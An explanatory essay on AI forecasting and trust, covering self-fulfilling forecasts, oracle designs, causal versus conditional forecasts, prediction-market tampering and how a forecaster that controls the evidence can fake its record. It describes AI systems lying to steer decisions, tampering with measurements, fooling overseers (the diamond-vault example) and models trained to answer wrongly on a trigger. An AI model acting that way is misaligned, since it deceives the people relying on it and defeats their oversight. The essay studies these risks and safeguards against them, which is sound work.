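Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, worries about leaving any such choice to the system. He imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, when her investors will also read the answer. If 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate once announced, her question doesn't determine which one the system should give, and by picking one the system sets her chances of success. Heitzig proposes that the system instead report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed mathematical rule. For simple questions, and under a mild assumption, the set is a range from the probability if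 no forecast is given to the accurate forecast that the system would reach by repeatedly revising that probability.

If the bank has a 10% chance of a run when the newspaper publishes nothing, this rule gives a single forecast, 10%. That is sensible, but depositors wouldn't learn from it that a run could also be self-fulfilling. Heitzig's second version includes every accurate forecast, so it would give both 10% and 97%. This describes the bank more fairly but is little help to someone deciding whether to withdraw her savings.

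### Forecasts scored only when nobody has read them

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a more direct way to remove the incentive. An "oracle" here is an AI system that does nothing except answer questions. Their design works like this:

1. The system gives its forecast, and a random draw decides whether anyone will see it.
2. Usually people do see it. The system gets a reward of zero, whatever happens next.
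3. Occasionally the forecast stays hidden. An automatic process waits for the outcome and rewards the system for accuracy with a proper scoring rule.

The system can earn a reward only when nobody has read its forecast, so it gains nothing from influencing readers. Its best strategy is to report what it expects to happen if the forecast stays hidden. For the bank, this would presumably be 10%, which is also accurate if the forecast is published.

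A forecast that would be accurate if kept hidden can be wrong once published. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. An accurate published forecast would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

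Heitzig objects that such a system describes the wrong world, because anyone reading the forecast knows it didn't stay hidden. An investor in one of the 26 companies would agree. But the objection is weaker when the forecast is a warning. A forecast that ignores its own effect suits the council, which wants to know how bad things would get if nobody reacted so that it can decide whether to react.

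The design has practical drawbacks, though. The system learns only from hidden forecasts, so people have to go without some of the forecasts they asked for. They also can't ask a second system when the first answer stays hidden, because the first system might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people read the second answer. A hidden forecast about 2040 would have to stay hidden until 2040, so the council would have to vote without it.

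### How a heeded warning spoils the record

Suppose a system correctly tells 100 towns that each has a 70% chance of water rationing unless it builds a reservoir. Sixty towns build one, which cuts their risk to 5%, and three of them ration water anyway. Of the 40 that don't build, 28 ration water. A journalist who counts rationing in 31 of the 100 towns will report that the system exaggerated the risk more than twofold.

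The fair test uses only the 40 towns that didn't build, and 28 out of 40 is exactly 70%. But the more seriously people take a forecaster, the fewer such towns there will be. If every council built whenever the forecast was at least 60%, nobody could test a forecast of 60% or more. A vendor could tell every town 90% without harming its record, because each council that believed the forecast would build, and nobody could then check it. The council should therefore ask how many of the vendor's high forecasts came with a condition that was later met.

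Some indirect evidence may come from the few towns, if any, that received a high forecast but couldn't afford to build a reservoir. A hydrologist can also use later river levels to estimate whether a town with a reservoir would have run short of water without one. This estimate also depends on a model, but it doesn't require predicting the rainfall.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

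Using only the towns that didn't build raises another problem, because they may differ from those that did. Suppose a reservoir halves the risk of rationing wherever a town builds one. Without reservoirs, dry towns have an 80% risk and wet towns a 20% risk, and dry towns are more likely to build:

| Towns | Build | Of these, ration | Don't build | Of these, ration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dry | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
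| 100 wet | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| All 200 | 100 | 34 (34%) | 100 | 32 (32%) |

The bottom row makes reservoirs look slightly harmful. The probability of rationing is 34% *given that* a town builds and 32% given that it doesn't. Both conditional probabilities are correct, but they reflect the fact that a town that chooses to build is probably dry. The council wants to know what building would *cause*, so it has to compare towns of the same kind. Across all 200 towns, the risk would be 50% if none built and 25% if all did.

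In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a weak economy in 2027 may be more likely if the Democrats win the 2026 elections, because voters may turn to them when the economy is already weak. This wouldn't show that electing Democrats harms the economy. A prediction market has trouble determining whether it does, since it can pay out only on events that people observe.

Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested to Astral Codex Ten that a causal forecast could be built from many conditional ones. A system would forecast rationing separately for dry towns that build, dry towns that don't, and so on, then compare towns that differ only in whether they build. Ten yes-or-no factors give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. It would be absurd to ask a person for that many forecasts, but an AI system would need only some computing time. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company is trying a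 version of this method, but that nobody has studied whether it is accurate.

The method depends on including the factors that matter. If the system leaves out dryness in the example above, the other factors may not make up for it. The council could ask which factors the system held constant when it compared building with not building, and whether the reservoir would change any of them. Holding future water storage constant, for instance, would hide most of the reservoir's benefit.

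### Why the council might have to choose at random

A forecaster that compares options can also influence which one people choose. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 how this can reward the forecaster for lying. Hudson's version of their example uses a logarithmic score, but the Brier score works too. Suppose the reservoir has a 50% chance of preventing rationing and repairing the pipes has a 25% chance. The council will choose whichever option has the higher forecast, and it can score only the forecast for that option.

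If the system is honest, the council builds the reservoir, and the system's expected Brier score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it instead gives the reservoir a 20% chance, the council repairs the pipes. The system's honest forecast of 25% for the pipes has an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. The council has chosen the worse plan, and nobody can test the false 20% because the reservoir is not built. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the council always picks the option that looks best.

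Yiling Chen and colleagues found a solution in 2011, for use in decision markets, where traders forecast the results of each option and someone chooses between the options on the basis of the prices. The decision-maker must give every option some chance of selection, and divide the forecaster's penalty by that chance. Suppose the council takes the better-looking option 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. A forecast for the less favoured option then counts one time in twenty, but with twenty times the penalty. On average, both forecasts count in full whichever option looks better:

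- An honest system expects a total penalty of 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375.
- A system that gives the reservoir 20% expects an extra 0.3² = 0.09, which makes 0.5275.

The random choices would also help with the causal problem. If chance determines which towns build, dry towns are no more likely to build than wet ones, and the conditional probability equals the causal effect. Medical trials assign treatments at random for the same reason.

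*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that the random rule can still strongly favour good options. But one time in twenty, the council would have to adopt the plan it believes is worse, and explain to residents that it did so to keep its forecaster honest. Hudson doubts that people can commit to this when some options are bad enough. Choosing bad options less often doesn't fully solve the problem, because it then takes far more decisions to test the forecasts about them. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) argues that such randomisation isn't always necessary, at least when a lender is choosing borrowers.

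Hudson proposes using two forecasters and scoring each by how much it beats the other. Steering the council towards a more predictable plan then improves both raw scores equally, so neither forecaster gains. Suppose one system gives the reservoir 20%, the other gives an honest forecast of 50%, and the council acts on the more favourable forecast for each plan, so it builds the reservoir. The system that forecast 20% then has an expected score 0.09 worse than the other's. If both forecast 20%, either can gain an expected 0.09 by switching to the honest 50%.

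This lets the council always choose the plan that looks best, but Hudson's main proof assumes that both forecasters have access to the true probabilities. Two products built on the same language model might share the same mistake, and then neither would gain anything by exposing it. Hudson also tested the method in a toy environment, where training forecasters against each other made them more accurate and could remove manipulative behaviour they had already learned.

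### Replaying history in Freeciv

It is unclear how well current AI systems handle any of this. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's report, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and the systems did not seem to fully understand them. The experts expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden leap once a system grasps the idea. They thought AI systems were still worse at these questions than top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess how the systems compared with an average smart person. A new benchmark was due within a few months.

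Causal forecasts are harder to test, because nobody can run the same decade both with and without a reservoir. The institute therefore uses Freeciv, a free strategy game similar to Civilization, in which players build cities, develop technology and fight wars. Researchers can save a game, change one thing, and replay it from that point as often as they like.

Suppose a system forecasts that building walls will cut a city's risk of capture from 60% to 40%. The researchers could load the saved game 400 times with walls and 400 times without, and count how often the city falls. The measured difference would usually be within about seven points of the true one. They could also run games in which the players decide whether to build walls. Players probably build them where they expect an attack, so cities with walls might fall more often than cities without. If the system gave the same answer for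 both cases, the researchers could use these results to prove that it was confusing a conditional probability with a causal effect.

The real world is harder to forecast than a game with fixed rules, but the hope in Astral Codex Ten is that the gaps in accuracy between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting are similar in both. A system that loses a lot of accuracy on causal questions in Freeciv would then also lose a lot on questions about reservoirs. This is plausible but untested. The replays also leave out how people react to a forecast, unless the researchers let the players read the forecasts. A system could learn exactly how much walls protect a city and still be unable to predict what households will do when they read "70%" in the newspaper.

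## When the forecaster also controls the evidence

A published forecast can change whether the city rations water. A forecaster can also change what people learn about the water supply without affecting the supply itself. Suppose the council buys its forecasts from the vendor, follows river levels on the vendor's website, and asks the vendor's assistant to summarise the news about drought. By 2030, everything the councillors have read agrees with the forecast. This agreement should reassure them only if they would have read something different had the forecast been wrong.

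Filtered evidence is evidence that a person sees only because some party chose to show it. The selection can mislead even if every item is true.

### From ranking to declaring the outcome

Control over evidence comes in degrees:

- *Ranking* decides which existing reports people see first.
- *Summarising* replaces the reports with someone's account of them.
- *Supplying the data* decides what there is to report.
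- *Declaring the outcome* decides whether the forecast came true.

The best evidence about ranking comes from a social network. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment that randomly gave active American users of X either an algorithmically ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions, including a 4.7 percentage point increase in giving priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as crime and immigration. According to Nature Asia, the algorithm showed more posts by activists and fewer by traditional news outlets.

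Switching the algorithm off did little to change people's views because, according to the University of St.Gallen, users kept following the accounts they had found through it. The university also reports that the experiment found no effect on which party people said they supported.

EBU (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union, found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news. In 31% of answers, the attributions were missing, misleading or wrong. EBU and BBC report an improvement in a comparison limited to the BBC, where the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. These figures measure carelessness more than control over the evidence, but they show how much a summary can alter what its source said without the reader noticing.

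A forecaster who can alter the evidence can make a wrong forecast count as correct, which may have happened in Paris in April 2026. The prediction market Polymarket settled bets on the city's daily high temperature using one sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that the sensor jumped to 22°C on two evenings that month, and that people who had bet on this won thousands of dollars. On the second evening, the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes (The Straits Times, *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*). France's weather service complained to the police of tampering. There were rumours that someone had used a hairdryer, but nobody had confirmed the cause when these reports appeared.

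Other bets have had similar trouble. *When prediction markets fail*, from the newsletter of the investment firm a16z crypto, describes a bet on who controlled territory in Ukraine. The bet depended on an online map that someone allegedly edited. The Straits Times reports an Israeli journalist's claim that Polymarket users pressured him to change a story about missile strikes.

Sometimes this control over the evidence is disclosed. PYMNTS's *The AI Prediction Market* describes a market on the spread of AI that PYMNTS co-created and for which it also publishes the measurements that settle the bets. The page calls these measurements independent. They may be independent of the traders, but they come from a company that wants the market to succeed.

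People with money at stake also help declare outcomes. Polymarket lets the owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote, whereas a staff member decides at Kalshi, another prediction market, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains. *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, a blog post by Gensyn, a company developing an alternative, cites a Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026 that found more than 300 disputes over the previous year in which a voter had an open bet on the question being decided.

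AI systems have begun to declare outcomes too, at least in research. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at FutureSearch that wrote 1,499 questions, forecast the answers and later decided what had happened. Three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro declared the outcomes, and a Claude model joined in when they disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the forecasters, and its Brier score of 0.134 beat GPT-5's 0.149.

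An expert checked 100 of the outcomes and found four errors: two wrong answers and two questions the system should have cancelled. Even a few errors could matter if they favoured one forecaster. A wrong outcome changes the gap between two forecasters' squared errors by twice the difference between their forecasts. Suppose that in the two wrong cases Gemini had given the declared answer 80% and GPT-5 had given it 60%. Each mistake would then have helped Gemini by 0.4. Together they would have added 0.008 per question over the 100 questions, about half of Gemini's lead. Two errors are too few to show whether anything like this happened, but using an unrelated judge would have removed the concern that the judge favoured its own forecasts.

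No AI forecaster in these cases deliberately shaped the evidence to protect its record, and no single party held all four kinds of control. AI systems that settle large disputed bets are still mostly at the planning stage. Chainlink's *The DeFi Moment for Prediction Markets* says the company is building one for subjective questions, such as whether a geopolitical event has occurred.

### What five confirmations are worth

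A councillor thinks it equally likely that a source is trustworthy or untrustworthy. From time to time she sees an observation that either confirms what the source told her or doesn't. If the source is trustworthy, each observation has a 0.9 probability of confirming it. If the source is untrustworthy, the probability is 0.3. By Bayes' rule, each confirmation multiplies her odds by

0.9 / 0.3 = 3

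Five independent confirmations multiply her odds by 3⁵ = 243. She started at 1 to 1, so she ends at 243 to 1, or 99.6% sure that the source is trustworthy.

Now suppose the source has twenty results and chooses which five to show her. An untrustworthy source will have at least five confirmations among its twenty about 76% of the time, and a trustworthy one almost always will. Seeing five confirmations therefore multiplies her odds that the source is trustworthy by only 1/0.76, or about 1.3. The results lose nearly all their value as evidence when the source selects them, even if none are faked.

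An untrustworthy source with more control over the evidence doesn't need luck. If it can arrange for confirmations to appear at the same 0.9 rate as a trustworthy source's, each one multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9 = 1, so even odds stay even after any number of confirmations.

Usually the councillor won't know whether the source has this much control. Let *c* be the probability that it controls everything she sees, supposing that it is untrustworthy. The probability that an untrustworthy source produces *n* confirmations in a row is then *c* × 0.9ⁿ + (1 − *c*) × 0.3ⁿ. Dividing the trustworthy source's 0.9ⁿ by this gives

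odds after *n* confirmations = 1 / (*c* + (1 − *c*)/3ⁿ)

As *n* grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero, but the first stays where it is. The odds can approach 1/*c* but never exceed it:

| Chance of total control, if untrustworthy | Odds after 5 confirmations | After 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 243 to 1 | 59,049 to 1 | none |
| 1% | 71 to 1 | 99.8 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
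| 10% | 9.6 to 1 | just under 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

(If she starts at odds other than even, the limit is her starting odds divided by *c*.)

At 10%, five confirmations have already lowered her suspicion almost as far as such confirmations can. They have nearly ruled out an ordinary bad source, which would have failed by now. About 96% of her remaining suspicion is that the source controls what she sees, and more confirmations of the same kind can't reduce that.

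A clumsy controller could reveal itself by making every observation confirm its forecasts. Thirty confirmations out of thirty should worry her, since a trustworthy source would achieve that only 4% of the time. With *c* at 10%, her odds would fall to about 0.4 to 1. A competent controller would include a few failures to avoid raising this suspicion.

The councillor has to estimate *c* from something other than the record. She can ask who owns the river gauges, who chose the news sources, and who will decide what counts as rationing. She may learn more from the answers than from another fifty successful forecasts.

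### Checking an instrument by its own readings

Philosophers call a simpler version of this problem bootstrapping. In *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000), Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver who believes her fuel gauge with no idea whether it is reliable. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and from this that the gauge was right this time. She does this every day for a month without ever looking in the tank, and concludes that the gauge is very reliable.

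A broken gauge would have passed her test just as easily, so the test shouldn't change her odds that the gauge is reliable. The same is true when the woman in Elga's example checks her colour vision against itself. Vogel used the gauge example to argue against theories that count a belief as knowledge simply because a reliable process produced it. If the gauge is reliable, such a theory seems to let the driver come to know this without checking the gauge against anything else.

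In *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002), Stewart Cohen argued that the same difficulty affects any theory that lets a source give us knowledge before we know that the source is reliable. For example, someone sees a table that looks red and concludes that it is red. If it is red, it can't be a white table under red lights, so she concludes that there is no trick with the lights. The logic is valid, but a white table under red lights would also have looked red, so the table's appearance should make her slightly more suspicious of the lights than she was before.

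The council could easily make this mistake. The vendor's website shows a dry month, so the councillors conclude that the month was dry and that the website is accurate. If they then use the month to confirm the vendor's drought forecast, they are relying on the vendor for both the forecast and the evidence that it was right.

One reply is that everyone is in this position with their own senses. Nobody can check their eyesight without using their eyes, another sense, or someone else's report, which they have to hear or read. If self-checking made a source untrustworthy, we could trust nothing. That seems right, so a lack of outside proof isn't enough on its own to reject the vendor.

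But checks on our senses can show that they are wrong. A stick half under water looks bent but feels straight, and a person who misjudges a step finds out when her foot lands. The driver's test could never have shown that the gauge was wrong, and Michael Titelbaum has called procedures like hers no-lose investigations. The vendor also earns a fee if the city builds, so the council has a particular reason to set *c* well above the value anyone would use for eyesight.

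### The diamond behind the camera

An AI system could mislead people even if it has passed tests that it might have failed. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI operates the vault's machinery, and its owners approve any plan that will end with the security camera showing the diamond. They would approve a plan that keeps the diamond safe, but also one that lets a thief take it after someone has put a picture of it in front of the camera.

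The AI may represent internally that the diamond has gone, so the owners train a "reporter" to answer questions using what the AI knows. They can reward correct answers only in cases where they know the answer themselves. Two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

1. One reports whether the diamond is really there, according to the AI.
2. The other works out what a person watching the camera would believe and reports that.

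The two reporters give the same answer whenever the owners can see what happened. They differ only when a trick has fooled the owners, and the training data leaves out those cases because nobody could have labelled them correctly. So a perfect training record doesn't change the odds of having one reporter rather than the other. Christiano and colleagues considered many ways to favour the first reporter, and for each they found a possible case in which it would fail.

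Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives an example closer to forecasting. An AI trained to predict share prices might develop powerful methods and interesting ideas about the world, but its developer would see only the predicted prices.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues later studied a small version of the problem. They trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question, then used simple classifiers to read the models' internal activity. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in accuracy between truthful and untruthful answers, and 75% on questions harder than those used to build the classifier. So the models still contained much of the correct information when they gave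 the wrong answer.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Fabien Roger and colleagues, studies a problem closer to the vault example. When several measurements all indicate success, a detector has to tell whether the success is real or something has interfered with the measurements. The paper's methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

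In both projects the researchers knew the right answers, so they could see when a method had worked. The same kind of check helps with a question such as whether the river records are genuine, because people can establish the answer for some records and test the method on those. It helps less with the forecast for 2040, because even a method that read the system's internal activity perfectly would give the council only the system's own estimate. That estimate might be honest, and well hidden until then, but still wrong.

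### When the source has discredited its critics

Outside evidence could break the deadlock, but a source that speaks first can weaken that evidence's effect. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two ways people come to hear only one side. In an epistemic bubble, they don't encounter other voices, perhaps because a feed omits those voices. In an echo chamber, they have learned to distrust them. Showing people the missing information may burst a bubble, but it can strengthen an echo chamber.

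By the earlier figures, an independent hydrologist's observation fails to confirm a trustworthy source 10% of the time and an untrustworthy one 70% of the time. If the hydrologist contradicts the vendor, the councillor's odds that the vendor is trustworthy should fall by a factor of seven. But suppose the vendor has already convinced the councillor that local hydrologists work for the farmers and will attack any forecast of shortages. The councillor now expects the hydrologist to contradict even a trustworthy vendor 70% of the time, so the contradiction multiplies her odds by 0.7/0.7 = 1, leaving them unchanged.

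The hydrologists' criticism can be worse than useless to her. If she thinks they would attack an honest vendor 90% of the time and a dishonest one 70% of the time, their attack multiplies her odds that the vendor is honest by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. She trusts the vendor more because it appears to have predicted its critics' behaviour correctly.

Nguyen stresses that people in an echo chamber may be reasoning carefully. Their problem is whom they trust, so more facts from people they distrust don't help much. He gives the example of a young white nationalist who escaped after a Jewish fellow student invited him to regular dinners. Once he trusted the student, he became willing to consider the evidence.

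Some warnings about critics are true, so the council can't treat every attack on a critic as a trick. Tobacco companies, for example, did pay for research that played down the dangers of smoking, and anyone who warned of this in advance helped the public. The council can ask whether it can check the stated reason elsewhere. Public records often show who pays a hydrologist. If the only reason given for distrusting her is that she disagrees with the vendor, the warning gives the council no useful information.

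AI assistants could let people build such filters for themselves. Someone might ask her assistant to protect her from persuasion by a group she finds repellent, and never learn that the group was right about something.

### One observation from outside

Suppose *c* is 10% and the councillor has reached the limit of 10 to 1, so more readings from the vendor's website would not raise the odds. The city's engineer drives to the bridge and reads the river level from the painted scale. The vendor didn't know she would go and can't alter what she sees. If her reading confirms the vendor's data, and the earlier probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 apply, the odds rise to 30 to 1.

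If her reading doesn't confirm the data, the odds fall to 10/7, about 1.4 to 1. So one failure on evidence the forecaster doesn't control lowers the odds more than any number of successes on evidence it controls can raise them.

The council has to be confident that the vendor doesn't control the observation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a vendor with total control of the website also controls the scale on the bridge. Such a vendor would then pass the test with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, so a pass multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 3. Repeated readings from the bridge now can't raise the odds above 20 to 1, because the chance that the vendor controls both the website and the scale is 10% × 50% = 5%.

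These readings test only the vendor's river data, not its forecast.

One objection is that this worry is exaggerated, because hardly anyone controls all the evidence and it is hard to fake one number without affecting other measurements. The Paris case supports this. Whoever may have heated the sensor didn't control the other weather stations, and Euronews (2026) reports that other sources showed different figures on the first evening. Humidity at the airport also dropped sharply around the time of the second spike. Ruben Hallali, who runs a weather company, told The Straits Times that he noticed quickly because his firm uses the same station for insurance policies and watches it closely.

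But the limit depends on which sources the councillor actually looks at, not on which ones exist. The other weather stations would have been no use to someone who read only the airport sensor. If a councillor gets all her information about the river from one website, its owner controls all her evidence, however many accurate gauges there are upstream. AI systems are convenient, which makes it easier to rely on a single source. A person who used to open five newspapers may now read one summary of them.

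### Rivals that might expose a manipulator

A second reply is that other systems will expose a dishonest one. The 1/*c* limit gives a rough measure of how much they help. Suppose again that *c* is 10%, and that three rivals each have a 50% chance of detecting and publicising any tampering. If those chances are independent, there is a one in eight chance that none of them will do so. If no rival complains, *c* therefore falls to about 1.25%, and the limit rises from 10:1 to about 80:1.

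If the three rivals run on the same model, or all buy their river data from the vendor, they may succeed or fail together. In that case they count as one rival, *c* falls only to about 5%, and the limit is 20 to 1. Silence is also evidence only if the council would have heard a complaint, which it might not if the vendor also summarises the council's news.

Forethought favours having many organisations with different political loyalties check claims about a central AI system, or train their own truth-seeking systems and see whether these tend to agree. It also wants governments, AI companies and opposition parties to get access to powerful forecasting tools at about the same time, so they can check one another. For the reservoir, this could mean giving the residents' association and the environmental regulator the same data and the same six weeks as the council.

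A rival that wants the vendor's contract may raise false alarms. But the council can check the particular reading that the rival complains about, as a judge can check a disputed claim in a debate between AI systems.

### Who should decide whether the forecast came true

When the forecaster has the strongest degree of control, the simplest safeguard is to let somebody else declare the outcome. A Gensyn post argues that a good judge should be "credibly neutral", meaning that its answer depends on what happened and never on who has bet what. The post adds that accuracy matters too, since a neutral judge can still be wrong.

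Gensyn proposes that an AI model, with its weights and instructions fixed before betting opens, give the first answer, which voters could overturn only by a large majority. An attacker would then need many votes to reverse a correct answer but only a few to protect a wrong one. Gensyn calculates that if the model is wrong 5% of the time, these two risks balance when overturning takes 95% of the votes. By its measure, the remaining exposure is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, compared with 0.5 when an attacker can influence the first answer.

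That measure averages over all questions, but an attacker cares about only one. Whenever the model is wrong, anyone with slightly more than 5% of the votes can keep the wrong answer in place. The errors also won't be random. Bosse and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the question allowed the source. Someone who can plant a convincing web page could then choose which question the model gets wrong. Gensyn acknowledges that its design needs protection against corrupted data, and that AI models make concentrated errors that an attacker could learn.

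An honest source can also be wrong by accident. a16z crypto recounts how a November 2025 contract on the end of a US government shutdown depended on when a federal agency's website showed that the shutdown was over. The president signed the funding bill on the 12th, but the site changed on the 13th, so traders who had correctly predicted the 12th lost.

"Water rationing" needs an equally careful definition, since it could include a ban on garden hoses or a week of low pressure. If the vendor defines it in 2040, it can choose the meaning that suits its forecast. The council could write the definition into the contract now, for instance as legal limits on indoor household use for at least seven days, and name the water regulator as the judge. The council shouldn't judge the outcome itself, since councillors who voted for a reservoir will want the forecast to have been right.

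A person can check automated judges fairly quickly by reviewing a random sample of questions. Bosse and colleagues' expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, so a sample of 100 took about 22 hours, while all 1,499 would have taken about 325. From that sample, they could estimate the error rate at roughly 5%, with an interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

### Registering forecasts and keeping human skill

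A dated public register would stop a vendor from deleting its misses, but only if it covers everything the vendor publishes, under every name. In an old swindle, a tipster writes to 1,024 people, telling half that a share price will rise and half that it will fall. He then repeats this with only the half who received the correct tip. After ten rounds, one person has received ten correct predictions in a row, each before the event. Her dated letters are genuine, but they are worthless as evidence unless she can also see the letters sent to the other 1,023 people.

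The register should also record where the data for each outcome will come from. Polymarket moved its Paris bets to a sensor at another airport on 19 April, four days after the second spike. This was a reasonable response to suspected tampering, but a vendor free to change sensors could wait to see which one matched its forecast. An independent body should have to approve any change. But registration does not stop a vendor from registering an honest-looking forecast and then tampering with the measurement.

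That requires someone who can notice a false reading. Hallali recognised one because he knew how the temperature at that airport normally behaves and had his own reason to watch it. The city's engineer may know the river similarly well. If the council dismisses her because the AI forecasts better, it also loses an observer, and it may not find another quickly when the readings start to look odd.

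Forethought raises the same concern on a larger scale. Once AI systems make all the decisions that matter, people will no longer lose influence through poor judgement, so they will be under less pressure to keep their beliefs accurate. It is hard to know how strong that pressure has been, since plenty of people with terrible judgement have done well.

Keeping human skill carries a risk, because people who feel entitled to overrule a better forecaster often make the result worse. The engineer needs a budget for reading gauges, permission to publish what she finds, and enough practice to recognise a strange number, but she doesn't need the power to change the 70%. She could also write down her own forecast before she sees the system's, which would keep her estimate independent and show over time whether her judgement adds anything.

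Forethought also suggests tests that don't require catching a vendor's misconduct as it happens. Independent evaluators could check whether an AI system contradicts itself with different audiences, or whether people answer questions on a subject better or worse after talking to it. Its most useful proposal for forecasting is to have a "red team" try to make an AI adviser as subtly misleading as possible about events 1 to 12 months away. Researchers would then see whether the people it advised noticed. Forethought says that if those people ended up with terrible forecasts, we should assume that a scheming AI could also mislead us about the more distant future.

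This partly avoids the problem with the vault, because the researchers know which adviser is lying. A failure would be strong evidence that people are easy to mislead, but a success would be weaker evidence that they are safe, since a later system may be better at misleading people than the red team was.

### Whether a bad start could become permanent

Filtered evidence can lead people to give up the means of correcting it. A council that trusts the vendor stops paying for its own gauges. This raises *c* and so lowers the limit on how much any future record can justify the council's trust. If *c* rises from 1% to 10%, the limit falls from 100:1 to 10:1. The councillors won't notice, because the confirmations look the same as before.

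Forethought argues more generally that people often choose the truth when they can see clearly which option leads to it, but that people with poor enough methods can't tell which methods are better. So bad methods may persist, and good ones may lead to better ones. Forethought gives this as one reason to act early, along with the possibility that people will accept a method more readily before they know whose side its results will favor.

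At the extreme, this becomes lock-in, which *Here Are The Pathways* defines as a feature of the world becoming stable for centuries or longer. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, William MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists institutions enforced by advanced AI and a global concentration of power among the mechanisms he has in mind. He says he isn't very confident that such events will happen.

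A complacent council is weak evidence that errors would last for centuries. Forethought's 2024 essay calls its case for path-dependence less solid than its case that AI will matter for how people form beliefs. It also says that its author may be able to imagine both a good and a bad future only because he doesn't know which is coming. Acting early could also entrench a mistake. If a city commits to a forecasting method before seeing its results, and the method is bad, the city will be bound to keep using it despite those results.

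The events in Paris also count against lock-in. Many people were watching, and several of them had money at stake. Traders and amateur weather watchers noticed the odd readings, the weather service investigated, and Polymarket changed the sensor, all within weeks. In July, France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket (Mamudi, 2026, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*).

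The experiment on X is less encouraging, because the effects of the ranked feed continued after people stopped using it. Similarly, a council that changes vendors after ten years may keep the news sources, data formats and consultants it came to rely on under the old vendor.

There is a limit to what any vendor could hide about water rationing, because residents will know if the taps run dry. But if the council builds the reservoir, people can judge the forecast only from river records and a model. If the vendor still supplies both, it will be judging its own forecast.
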